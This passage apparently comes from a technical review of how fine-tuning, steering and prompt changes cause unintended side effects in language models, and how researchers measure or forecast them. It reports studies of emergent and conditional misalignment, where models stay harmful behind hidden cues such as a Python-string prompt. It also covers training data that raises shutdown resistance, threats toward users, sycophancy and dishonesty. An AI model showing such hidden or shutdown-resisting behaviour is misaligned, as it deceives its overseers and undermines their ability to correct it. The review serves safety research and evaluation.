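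They also showed that the choice of protected inputs matters. In another experiment, they taught a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using conversations in which the user's proposed answer was always correct. The model also became more likely to confirm wrong answers. To prevent this on greatest common divisor problems, the examples of correcting users had to be about greatest common divisors, as examples from more distant subjects did not work. A penalty on a convenient set of prompts may therefore protect little beyond closely related subjects.

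A penalty computed on the training inputs can also allow narrow learning if it measures less than the whole output. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, found 20 internal features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and remove misalignment when steered. During fine-tuning on bad financial advice, they penalised only changes in these features, and only in the harmful direction. Across six training topics, this cut broad misalignment by 93% and lowered performance on the trained task by about 4%. At similar levels of task performance, it reduced misalignment more than KL regularisation did. However, they had to train a misaligned model and compare it with the original to find the features, whereas a KL penalty needs only the original model.

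### Interleaved data and inoculation prompts

Kaczér and colleagues recommend interleaving selected harmless examples with the fine-tuning data. For each harmless example, they compute how much less probable its answer is under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned one, and keep the examples with the largest relative gap. Many of the top examples are refusals, which they filter out because these made the trained model less coherent. The selected examples reduced broad misalignment to 1.0% with no loss of learning on the narrow task.

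Kaczér and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Soligo and colleagues, whose model stayed broadly misaligned with five good examples for every bad one. Kaczér and colleagues added just one harmless example for every twenty harmful ones, and even randomly chosen examples lowered broad misalignment after medical training from 19.8% to 4.4%. Model size may explain part of the difference, since the same proportion of random examples left a 32B model at 11.3%. The type of data probably matters too. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in general instructions, which resemble the general test questions, while Soligo and colleagues used good advice in other fields.

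If that resemblance matters, a model could learn to behave well on ordinary chat and stay harmful elsewhere. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in GPT-4o in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained the model on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked it the standard questions with and without a system prompt that requested the answer as a Python string.

| Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned, plain questions | Misaligned, Python-string prompt |
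|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |

In another dataset, only the recipes with fish contained poison. A GPT-4o model trained on a mixture with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Kaczér and colleagues' 24 general prompts are eight questions in three formats each, so they don't test for cues from legal or medical training data. KL measured on plain questions would probably miss this kind of misalignment too. A tester should add features of the training data to otherwise unrelated questions and measure both KL and behaviour on those.

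Inoculation prompts have a similar weakness. In Tan, Woodruff and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated broad misalignment in GPT-4.1 across three datasets, while the model still learned the narrow behaviours. Tan and colleagues suggest that the line makes the harmful answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change broadly. Consistent with this, a similar-looking prompt that did not mention the bad behaviour gave no protection. The method was less reliable on Qwen in Kaczér and colleagues' tests. It lowered broad misalignment from 30.3% to 4.5% in the 32B model, but left it at 11.5% in the 7B model.

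Restoring the inoculation prompt, or using a similar one, can bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models never or almost never gave their name as Hitler, compared with 31% of the time for a model trained without inoculation. With the training prompt restored, the inoculated models gave that name nearly every time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often had this effect. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that a variant of inoculation that uses an invented token is also sensitive to such cues.

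The harm was smaller when the model itself had written the training answers. After inoculated training on false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the training prompt 11.6% of the time when it had written the training data and 21.6% of the time when Qwen3-32B had written it. Dubiński and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B at five levels of mismatch and found more conditional misalignment when the training answers were less probable under the original model.

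### A KL limit during training and a KL reading afterwards

As with forgetting, constraining KL during training can reduce misalignment even if KL doesn't predict how misaligned a model will be. For KL to be a predictor, models with higher KL would have to be more misaligned across different edits. Kaczér and colleagues varied the penalty but did not report the KL of the finished models, so their results don't show whether this is true. The best evidence that KL predicts misalignment is the twofold difference between the narrow and broad solutions, but one of those solutions was trained with a KL penalty.

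Prediction is also harder in principle, because KL counts harmless changes as well as harmful ones. A proper test would fine-tune a few dozen models without any penalty, some on harmful data and some on harmless data, and check whether KL on general questions distinguishes the misaligned models from the rest. The insecure code and the same code requested for a security class would make a good pair, because the training answers are identical but only the model trained on the first becomes misaligned on plain questions.

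A constraint also protects a model only while it is applied. When Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty from their narrow models and continued training on the same medical data, the steering vector and the LoRA models all returned to the broad solution. Kaczér and colleagues describe the unpenalised training needed for this as "minimal". Conversely, adding the penalty to a broadly misaligned model eventually made it narrow. So a low KL at the end of penalised training describes that model accurately but is weak evidence of how the same model will behave after a customer's next fine-tune.

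A training constraint can stop preventing misalignment if training continues for long enough. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, misalignment gradually returned over several passes through the data, even with strong penalties on the 20 features, because the model had come to rely on other features at the same layer that had the same effect. Copying the original model's activations at that layer into the trained model removed the misalignment, and also penalising the other features kept it lower. The penalty on the first 20 features would have looked satisfied throughout, so developers need a different measure to check whether a training constraint worked.

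## Predicting behaviour on untested questions from tested ones and from the training data

A developer can run a test or measure KL divergence only on questions someone has chosen, but users will ask many others. Several research groups have tried to predict how a fine-tuned model will answer those from its answers in another domain, the original model's activations, or the training data. Many of the predictions beat guessing, but the most accurate predictions of harmful answers cover only kinds of question already tested on other fine-tuned models.

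### A straight line between two domains

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open chat models on one kind of bad advice and measured how often the same behaviour appeared on other topics. For unsafe behaviour, they trained on medical or extreme-sports advice and also tested the models on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social advice. For sycophancy (here, agreeing with whatever the user believes), they trained on legal or medical advice and also tested on finance, security and sport. They varied the learning rate, the LoRA rank and other settings, so some models barely changed and others almost always gave bad advice.

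Rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a plot of one domain's rate against another's tends to curve. The probit transform straightens it. It replaces a rate $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. Mukherjee and colleagues then fit a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

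With an intercept $\alpha$ of −0.5 and a slope $\beta$ of 0.8, for example, the line gives these rates:

| Trained domain | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other domain | 0.9% | 6% | 31% | 70% | 91% |

A simple model produces such a line. Suppose training raises a single quantity $t$, the model's general tendency towards unsafe advice, and the model answers a question unsafely once $t$ exceeds that question's threshold. If the thresholds in each domain follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the unsafe rate is $\Phi((t-\mu)/\sigma)$. Eliminating $t$ between the two domains gives

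$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) = \frac{\mu_{\text{trained}} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\sigma_{\text{other}}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{trained}}}{\sigma_{\text{other}}}\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

This resembles Evans's suggestion that each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious in general. The straight lines fit that idea but don't prove it, since two separate tendencies that happen to grow together would also produce them.

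### How well the line predicts a new model

When Mukherjee and colleagues pooled the five models, all 14 fits in their main comparison had an $R^2$ of at least 0.9. The values are this high partly because the learning rates differed by up to a factor of a million, and such a wide range makes a high $R^2$ easier to reach, as with the image classifier.

The stricter test fits the line to four of the five models and then predicts the fifth model's rates. It covers 18 pairs of domains.

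| | Unsafe answers | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Tests (one model, one pair of domains) | 50 | 40 |
| Median $R^2$ on the model left out | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Tests with a negative $R^2$ | 7 | 0 |
| Median typical error, in percentage points | 10.1 | 9.9 |

A negative $R^2$ means that the line did worse than always guessing the left-out model's own average. One example is OLMo-3-7B, trained on sports and tested on cooking, with an $R^2$ of −6.81. The typical error for this model was 14.3 points, not much above the usual 10, but its cooking rates hardly varied, so even moderate errors gave a very low $R^2$. The error in points is more useful. An error of 10 points is small enough to distinguish a model that gives unsafe advice half the time from one that rarely does, but far too large to establish that a rate is below 1%.

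The line must also be calibrated in the target domain. To forecast cooking advice from medical advice, someone must already have fine-tuned several models on medical advice and tested them on cooking. The line can therefore forecast a new model's behaviour only in a domain where earlier models have been tested. The cooking test had only 144 prompts, so a developer who has them could run them on the new model instead.

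The line may be more useful for spotting unusual edits. The models that Soligo and colleagues trained with a KL penalty often gave bad medical advice but gave no misaligned answers to general questions. Such a model would probably fall far below a line fitted to ordinary fine-tuning runs, so a developer who used the line to estimate such a model's side effects would overestimate them. Mukherjee and colleagues did not include this kind of penalty.

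Each line also applies only to rates scored with the same rule used to fit it. Mukherjee and colleagues scored 547,156 answers twice, classing 25.4% as unsafe with their own instructions and 4.3% with those from the original work on emergent misalignment. Both sets of scores gave straight lines. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compared eight models and 13 training datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in which of eight harmful behaviours they showed, so a rate doesn't describe the kind of harm.

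### Which training choices change the slope

A setting that lowers the slope lets the model learn the trained behaviour with less of it spreading. LoRA rank and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, barely lowered it. For unsafe advice on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the slopes within each domain differed by at most 0.13 across full fine-tuning and LoRA ranks from 1 to 256, and by at most 0.13 across levels of weight decay. These settings reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less, so a lower-rank update is not necessarily narrower.

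The depth of the trained layers mattered much more. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers, the slope from medical to DIY advice was 0.63 for the first three and 0.37 for the last three. The slope was lower for the last three layers than for the first three in all ten pairs of unsafe-advice domains.

A lower slope can come with a higher intercept, so they also compared pairs of runs whose unsafe rates in the trained domain were within two points of each other. Across 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers lowered the unsafe rate in the other domain by a median of only 2 points, but many of those runs had learned very little. Among pairs in which both runs gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the trained domain, the median reduction was 28 points.

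Unlike unsafe advice, sycophancy was about as strong in the other domains as in the trained one, whichever layers were trained. So a parameter distance reported layer by layer might help to predict how far unsafe advice spreads, but probably not how far sycophancy does.

### Distance from a prompt to the training data

The line gives one rate for a whole domain. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to rank individual prompts, using only the original model:

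1. Run the original model on the training prompts, record the activation vector at each prompt's last token in one of the middle layers, and average these vectors to get $\mu$.
2. Record the same vector, $h$, for a new prompt.
3. Compute the distance, $1 - \cos(h, \mu)$.

Unlike the activation distances in earlier sections, which compared two models on the same text, this one compares two texts in one model, so it can be computed before training.

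Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They tested the fine-tuned models on 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of real conversations, after removing prompts that offered little opportunity for a harmful answer. GPT-5.4 scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance from the training data, divided them into groups of at most 20, and correlated distance with each group's mean score. The average Spearman correlation was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to receive more harmful answers. For the original models it was −0.07, which means the pattern came from the fine-tuning.

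Grouping makes the correlation look stronger than it is for single prompts, because averaging over 20 prompts removes most of the variation between them. If that variation is independent from prompt to prompt, a correlation of −0.73 between group means corresponds to only about −0.23 between single prompts. Li and colleagues also report the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, though the pattern appears at many layers. Distance is therefore a reasonable way to pick a batch of risky prompts, but it does not reliably predict behaviour on any one of them.

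Distance may also partly reflect how open-ended a prompt is. A request for life advice leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request to translate a sentence. For the three advice datasets, which account for eight of the 12 combinations, the more open-ended prompts were also closer to the training data. Insecure code showed no strong link between the two, yet four models trained on it still had correlations from −0.64 to −0.86 on the full set of 2,000 unfiltered prompts. Open-endedness can't explain those correlations, but it could explain much of the result for advice. Comparing prompts that are equally open-ended would show whether distance matters on its own.

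GPT-5.4's scores are rough, with a correlation of 0.60 with the researchers' own ratings on a sample of 200 answers. Random scoring errors would normally hide a real relationship rather than create a false one. A tendency to overrate the harm in open-ended answers would be a bigger problem, because it could produce the pattern in the advice datasets.

The distance depends only on the training prompts, so a developer can't use it to determine whether the data is harmful. The secure and insecure code datasets contain the same requests, so their distances are the same, but only the insecure code causes broad misalignment. If the data is harmful, the distance can help a developer predict where the harm will appear.

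### The same question in other words

The distance also fails to predict the effect of small changes in wording. Li and colleagues made 200 versions of each of eight standard questions by adding random tokens to the end, and sampled 30 answers to every version. In four fine-tuned models, the harmfulness scores for versions of the same question had an average spread of 52 to 74 points, so results from one wording are weak evidence of how a model responds to the question in general. Distance explained almost none of this variation in the three models with reported correlations, which ranged from −0.12 to −0.06. For paraphrases, the correlations ranged from −0.23 to +0.07.

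They did better by fitting a direction $v$ so that $(h-\mu)^\top v$ matched a fine-tuned model's scores on the 822 prompts, with $h$ now averaged over a whole response. This product correlated with the scores at 0.53 to 0.75 when random tokens were added, and at 0.33 to 0.42 on paraphrases. But the fit requires the fine-tuned model and its answers to hundreds of prompts, so it can't be used as a warning before training.

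Zhang and colleagues fitted a similar predictor and, unlike Li and colleagues in the distance experiment, tested it on single questions. They trained a regression to predict a fine-tuned model's scores from the original model's activations on 1,414 general questions and 320 questions about harm. On questions left out of the fit, they report an $R^2$ of 0.22 to 0.52 and a typical error 3 to 7.5 points smaller than from always guessing the average. A developer could use such a predictor to score only some questions and estimate the rest, provided the rest are of the same kind.

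### Movement along persona vectors

A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when a prompt tells it to show a trait, such as malice, and when a prompt tells it to suppress that trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they showed that these vectors predict the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. If $\bar h_0$ and $\bar h_1$ are the average activations of the original and edited models on the same inputs, the movement along a vector $v$ is

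$$\frac{(\bar h_1 - \bar h_0)^\top v}{\|v\|}.$$

Unlike KL divergence, this measure has a sign, so it distinguishes a model that has become more malicious from one that has become less so. It needs the edited model and a separate vector for each trait, so it misses changes in traits that nobody listed.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested whether such vectors can forecast side effects before training. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and trained four base models on single values. They measured how training on one value changed a model's support for the others in 11,188 scenarios where two values conflict. If support for a value goes from $a$ to $a'$, the effect is $(a'-a)/(1-a)$ for a rise and $(a'-a)/a$ for a fall. For example, a rise from 60% to 80% closes half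 the gap to 100%, so the effect is 0.5.

For each pair of values, they compared this effect with the similarity between the two values' representations in the original model. The best activation-based methods, a group that includes persona vectors, reached a rank correlation of 0.45. Comparing written descriptions gave 0.05, so values with similar descriptions don't necessarily change together in training. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions while training on $A$ can affect $B$ more than training on $B$ affects $A$. A correlation of 0.45 is useful for deciding which pairs to test first, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

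A direction taken from one edit may not work for another. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, Li and colleagues found that the misalignment directions from training on medical advice and on insecure code were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity −0.04). Removing the medical direction from the medical model's activations cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. These directions came from fine-tuned models, whereas persona vectors come from prompts, so the result is a reason for caution about persona vectors but does not test them.

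### Simulating the training with an average activation

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to forecast the size of a side effect without training the model. They average the original model's activations at the last token of each training example, multiply the average by a number $\alpha$, and add it to the activations at every layer while the model answers test questions. This treats fine-tuning as if it added a constant vector.

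Their main datasets look harmless but change what the model names as its favourite animal, place or leader. On Qwen3-14B, the model named the target this often:

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast was close for the two small changes, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. On Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the forecast for pandas was 23.2%, but the figure after training was 63.4%.

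Even these figures may overstate how well the method predicts. Wang and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 8 and selected the best result as the prediction. If "best" means closest to the outcome, a developer could not make that selection before training. The forecast depends heavily on $\alpha$. With the vector averaged over four examples, the Reagan forecast was 15.6% at $\alpha = 1$, 17.6% at 2 and zero at 3, where the model's text starts to break down. The method takes less computing time than fine-tuning (about 450 seconds against 2,519 for pandas on Qwen3-14B), but without a rule for choosing $\alpha$ in advance, it gives at best a hint about the direction of the change.

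### Finding concepts in preference data

Preference data gives a forecaster more to work with, because each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the ideal solution for training with a KL penalty and split the reward into separate concepts:

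$$\log \pi_\star(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x),$$

where $c_i$ scores how strongly an answer shows concept $i$ and $K(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The formula assumes that the concepts are statistically independent. If preferred answers happen to contain more flattery, training rewards flattery too, whatever the developers intended. To find such concepts, Bhalla and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into many individual features, and test which features differ between preferred and rejected answers.

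Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, reports an $R^2$ of 0.9 between the predicted changes and what the model learned. Goodfire sells this method as part of a product. Also, an $R^2$ across many concepts could be high even if the forecast for one important concept is wrong.

One of its examples shows why an average test score can miss a side effect. The researchers expected DPO on Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs, to make models more sycophantic, but tests showed almost no overall change. Their concept analysis pointed to a narrow exception. When users asked nonsensical or pseudo-profound questions about physics, the trained model praised them, while the earlier model had answered neutrally. Few developers would have written a test for that. Even knowing the cause, the researchers could only partly remove the behaviour.

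### Can people or language models foresee side effects by reading the data?

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, an effect discovered only after deployment. Researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising effects, too few to test forecasting methods properly, so Ye and colleagues built a way to produce such datasets automatically.

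Researchers searched for datasets of about 150 questions and answers that look like ordinary training data but make a chosen behaviour more common in a model trained on them. In one search method, a language model repeatedly edits descriptions of the most promising datasets so far. The researchers scored candidates by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B on each one. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 still raised the target behaviour when a stronger judge rescored the fine-tuned models' answers. These datasets cover eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and acting distressed. One dataset contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

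Some of the datasets are unsurprising. The final selection required only that the behaviour increased, and in 80% of the collection at least one of the three language models acting as auditors caught the behaviour.

Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to read a sample of 64 datasets and pick the side effect of each from the list of eight. They analysed 168 predictions from 21 people. Many datasets caused several of the behaviours, so the researchers' accuracy depends on which answers count as correct.

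| Correct answer | Guessing | People | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour the search had targeted | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The 86% overstates how well GPT-5.6 Sol can predict behaviour from the data. About 67% of the sampled datasets made the model trained on them more likely to resist shutdown, and GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave that answer when it didn't name the target. Always giving that answer would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than the researchers were. The gap between 57% and 21% is better evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can find things in the data that people miss.

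A developer also has no list of eight possibilities to choose from, so in a harder version, Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and proposed four side effects in its own words. For 19% of the datasets, none of the four matched the target.

Some of the remaining difficulty may come from the models being trained. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other Qwen and Llama models on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five. The share was 84% for datasets whose effects the auditors predicted correctly and 53% for those every auditor missed. If an effect appears in one model and not in another, nobody can predict it reliably from the data alone. Some effects also did not recur when the researchers trained on the same dataset again, and many effects were modest. The datasets are synthetic and tiny compared with those companies use, so prediction accuracy on real training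 data could be quite different.

### What each forecast needs and which questions it covers

| Forecast | What it needs | Before training? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit line | The new model's rate in the trained domain, and other fine-tuned models tested in both domains | No | A new model in a domain already tested on others |
| Activation distance | The original model and the training prompts | Yes | Any prompt, but only as a ranking |
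| Regression on activations | The original model's activations and the edited model's scores on some questions | No | More questions of the same kind |
| Movement along a persona vector | Both models and a vector for the trait | No | Any trait that someone has named |
| Average activation added to the model | The original model, the training data and test questions | Yes | A named behaviour on chosen questions |
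| Concepts in preference data | An interpreted model and pairs of answers | Yes | Behaviours that nobody thought to test |
| A language model reading the data | A sample of the training data | Yes | Behaviours that nobody thought to test |

These forecasts can be combined. A language model is inexpensive to run on the training data and can suggest behaviours to worry about, even if many of its suggestions are wrong. Researchers can then use activation distance to pick prompts from real traffic that test for those behaviours, much as they use keys in fact editing to identify related facts before an edit. Because distance is such a weak predictor for single prompts, the sample should include some distant prompts and several wordings of each important question.

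The same prompts could be used to measure KL divergence after training. Li and colleagues did not compare distance with KL, so it is unknown whether KL is larger on the nearby prompts, or whether distance still helps predict harm once the KL on each prompt is known. The models and the 822 prompts already exist, so this comparison would need no new training.

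## Steering and prompt changes, which leave the weights untouched

Adding a vector to a model's activations or rewording its prompt can change its behaviour without changing its weights, so any distance between weights, Fisher-weighted or not, is zero. KL divergence and test suites still work, and researchers have also tried measures based on the added vector, the wording of the prompt and the activations.

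### Steering and sparse autoencoder features

Steering replaces the activation vector $h$ at a chosen layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Like a persona vector, $v$ is usually the difference in average activations between prompts that show a behaviour and prompts that don't.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies thousands of directions at once. It is a separate small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

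$$h \approx b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, and training keeps most of the coefficients $z_f$ at zero for any one token. Each $f$ is a feature, which researchers interpret by reading the texts on which $z_f$ is large. Someone who finds a feature for French text can steer with it by adding $\alpha d_f$. One dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B has about 32,000 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space. They can't all be at right angles, so adding one direction often adds a little of several others.

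### Predicting a feature's side effects

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether such overlaps reveal in advance which features will steer cleanly. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models, with $\alpha = 1$ at the last token of short Wikipedia passages, and gave each feature two labels:

- Stability is how consistently the feature pushes the model's raw token scores in one direction. It is the average cosine similarity between the change in each passage and the mean change over all passages.
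- Collateral effect is the number of features at a later layer that move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the token scores. The division keeps a feature from looking worse merely because it has a strong effect.

The second label is only a proxy for harm. If steering a French feature also activates one for Paris, Paris counts as collateral.

The predictors came from four sources: the geometry of the feature's vectors, its activity on ordinary text, the features active alongside it, and its direct effect on the token scores. One geometric predictor, crowding, is how similar $d_f$ is to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. A later feature $u_j$ changes by about $\alpha\,\nabla u_j^\top d_f$, so a direction that overlaps with many others should disturb many features.

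Duan fitted a regression on some features and used it to predict the labels of the rest. In a second test on new passages, Duan steered the features with the best and worst predictions.

| Model | Correlation with stability | Correlation with collateral count | Stability, predicted clean vs messy | Collateral per effect, predicted clean vs messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 vs 0.54 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
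| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.88 vs 0.80 | 0.68 vs 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.17 vs 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 vs 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.22 vs 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 vs 0.28 |

These predictions beat ones based only on how often a feature is active. They also beat predictions based on the length of the added vector, at least in the first three models, where every $d_f$ has practically the same length, so length can't rank the features. In Llama, choosing features by prediction cut the collateral effect by about a quarter. But the low stability in Gemma and Llama means the same vector pushed the token scores in very different directions in different passages, even for features that Duan's method rated clean.

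Crowding was the best single predictor in GPT-2, but the direct effect on token scores best predicted collateral effects in Pythia and Llama. A developer therefore has to steer a sample of features in their own model before predicting the others, just as using the probit line requires other fine-tuned models. When Duan used a dictionary four times as large with Llama, the labels were still predictable, but the benefit of choosing features was in stability rather than collateral effect.

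Duan varied the steering strength $\alpha$ only in GPT-2. The features with clean predictions kept their advantage in stability at $\alpha = 0.5$, 1 and 2, but their advantage in collateral effect was no longer statistically significant at $\alpha = 2$. The fixed threshold of 0.05 may explain this, since stronger steering moves more features past it in both groups. Stability stayed at 0.60 at all three strengths. A linear response would also keep stability constant, because doubling $\alpha$ would double every change without altering its direction.

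Even the strongest steering setting was probably mild. At $\alpha = 1$, the average KL in GPT-2 was below 0.0005 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the average change in any next-token probability was at most 1.6 percentage points. Steering strong enough to change a model's behaviour could have quite different side effects.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures behaviour directly. The researchers find how strongly they can steer each behaviour before the text degrades. They then fit a line relating steering strength to a judge's score for every other behaviour, and collect the slopes in a matrix. They point out that a side effect shows up only on prompts where the affected behaviour could appear. For example, steering that weakens refusals may look harmless on cooking questions.

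### An average limit and a limit on every prompt

A developer can also limit KL on prompts outside the target behaviour. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, steers up to eight places in a network at once and sets three conditions for an acceptable intervention: the model's behaviour must be close enough to the target, the added vectors must be small enough, and the average forward KL on off-target prompts must stay below a limit. In the exam-question and refusal experiments, Zhang checked the KL condition only after fitting, on 32 multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

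Zhang compared applying a KL divergence limit of 0.001 nats to the average over the 32 prompts with applying it to each prompt. If every prompt must meet the limit, Pinsker's inequality implies that no next-token probability changes by more than 2.2 percentage points on any prompt. If only the average must meet it, one prompt can have a KL of 0.032 nats when the others have none, which raises the bound for that prompt to about 13 points.

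Zhang fitted each intervention eight times on different examples. Driver-OMP and Coverage-Driver are two methods of choosing where to steer.

| Target and method | Mean KL | Median KL | Largest KL | Runs passing on average | Runs passing on every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Driver-OMP | 0.0011 | 0.0002 | 0.041 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Refusal, Coverage-Driver | 0.0087 | 0.0021 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
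| Sentiment, Driver-OMP | 0.0055 | 0.0050 | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |
| Humanities questions, Driver-OMP | 0.50 | 0.050 | 15.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Humanities questions, Coverage-Driver | 0.11 | 0.050 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The two humanities rows have the same median KL, but a few extreme prompts make one row's mean more than four times as high as the other's. Reporting only medians would hide this difference.

The humanities figures probably overstate the side effects. Zhang steered the model on each off-target exam question along a direction computed from that same question with two answer options swapped, so part of the KL is the effect that steering was meant to have on questions of this kind.

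The runs that passed also changed the model's behaviour very little. Driver-OMP fell about 93% short of the requested change in refusal, and no refusal run came close enough to its target to count as a success. The KL was low partly because the edit hadn't worked, as with the fact-editing method WISE.

Passing on all 32 prompts guarantees the result only for those prompts. Even if they had been a random sample of real traffic, passing on all of them would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 9% of prompts exceed the limit. The rule also gets harder to pass as the tester adds prompts, so two results are comparable only if they use the same number of prompts.

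*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses off-target KL as a basis for comparison rather than as a limit. It compares each steering vector with control directions, some matched to it in length and others in off-target KL. If a control with equal KL changes the target behaviour just as much, the effect is not specific to the steering vector's direction.

### Fisher distance between two prompts

Rewording a prompt changes the model's input, so the natural Fisher matrix describes sensitivity to the input. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, freeze the weights and treat the prompt as the variable. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Let $x$ be the embeddings of the original message and $x + \delta$ those of the reworded one. The squared Fisher length of the change, measured at $x$, is

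$$\|\delta\|_x^2 = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(\delta^\top \nabla_x \log \pi(v \mid x))^2\big].$$

This is the formula for weights with the gradient taken with respect to the prompt, and half of it again approximates the KL only for small changes. Swapping a whole token is usually too large a change, so Cavanagh and colleagues also add up the length along the straight line from one prompt to the other:

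$$L = \int_0^1 \|\delta\|_{x + t\delta}\; dt.$$

The experiment used 200 customer messages written for a fictional bank's chatbot, with 50 variants of each made by replacing one token. The system prompt stayed fixed. Each distance was compared with the actual change in the distribution over the reply's first token, measured by the average of forward and reverse KL.

| Distance from the original message | Does it require running the new message? | Rank correlation, Qwen3-0.6B | Rank correlation, GPT-2-small |
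|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | No | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Fisher length at the original | No | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Fisher length at the new message | Yes | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Fisher length along the path | Yes | 0.90 | 0.94 |

One of the messages was "someone stole my card can you shut it down". Replacing "you" with "Vous" made Qwen reply entirely in French, the largest change among the 50 variants, and "vous" caused the second largest. Path length ranked "Vous" second and "vous" first. Euclidean distance ranked them 32nd and 44th, and the Fisher length at the original message ranked them 26th and 42nd. Euclidean distance could barely distinguish the variants, because the researchers chose replacement tokens close to the originals and the variants were all about equally far from the original message.

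The path length can't forecast a change, only describe it, because some of the six passes with derivatives it requires are at or near the new message. A single ordinary pass over that message gives the exact KL. Only the Fisher length at the original message could avoid running the variants, but on Qwen it was no better than Euclidean distance. The method also requires both messages to have the same number of tokens, so it can't measure the effect of adding a line to a system prompt.

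The path length works better because sensitivity changes along the way. Halfway between two messages, the Fisher length was about 1.6 times its value at the ends in Qwen and about four times in GPT-2. The two yes-or-no changes from the image-classifier discussion, in which a score falls by 6, show how adding up the length can correct a ranking:

| Probability of "yes" | Fisher formula at the start, nats | Half the squared path length, nats | Average of forward and reverse KL, nats |
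|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 0.2% | 4.50 | 1.08 | 1.49 |
| 99% → 20% | 0.18 | 2.04 | 2.38 |

The formula at the start puts the two changes in the wrong order, and the path length puts them in the right one.

### Deeper changes in the activations

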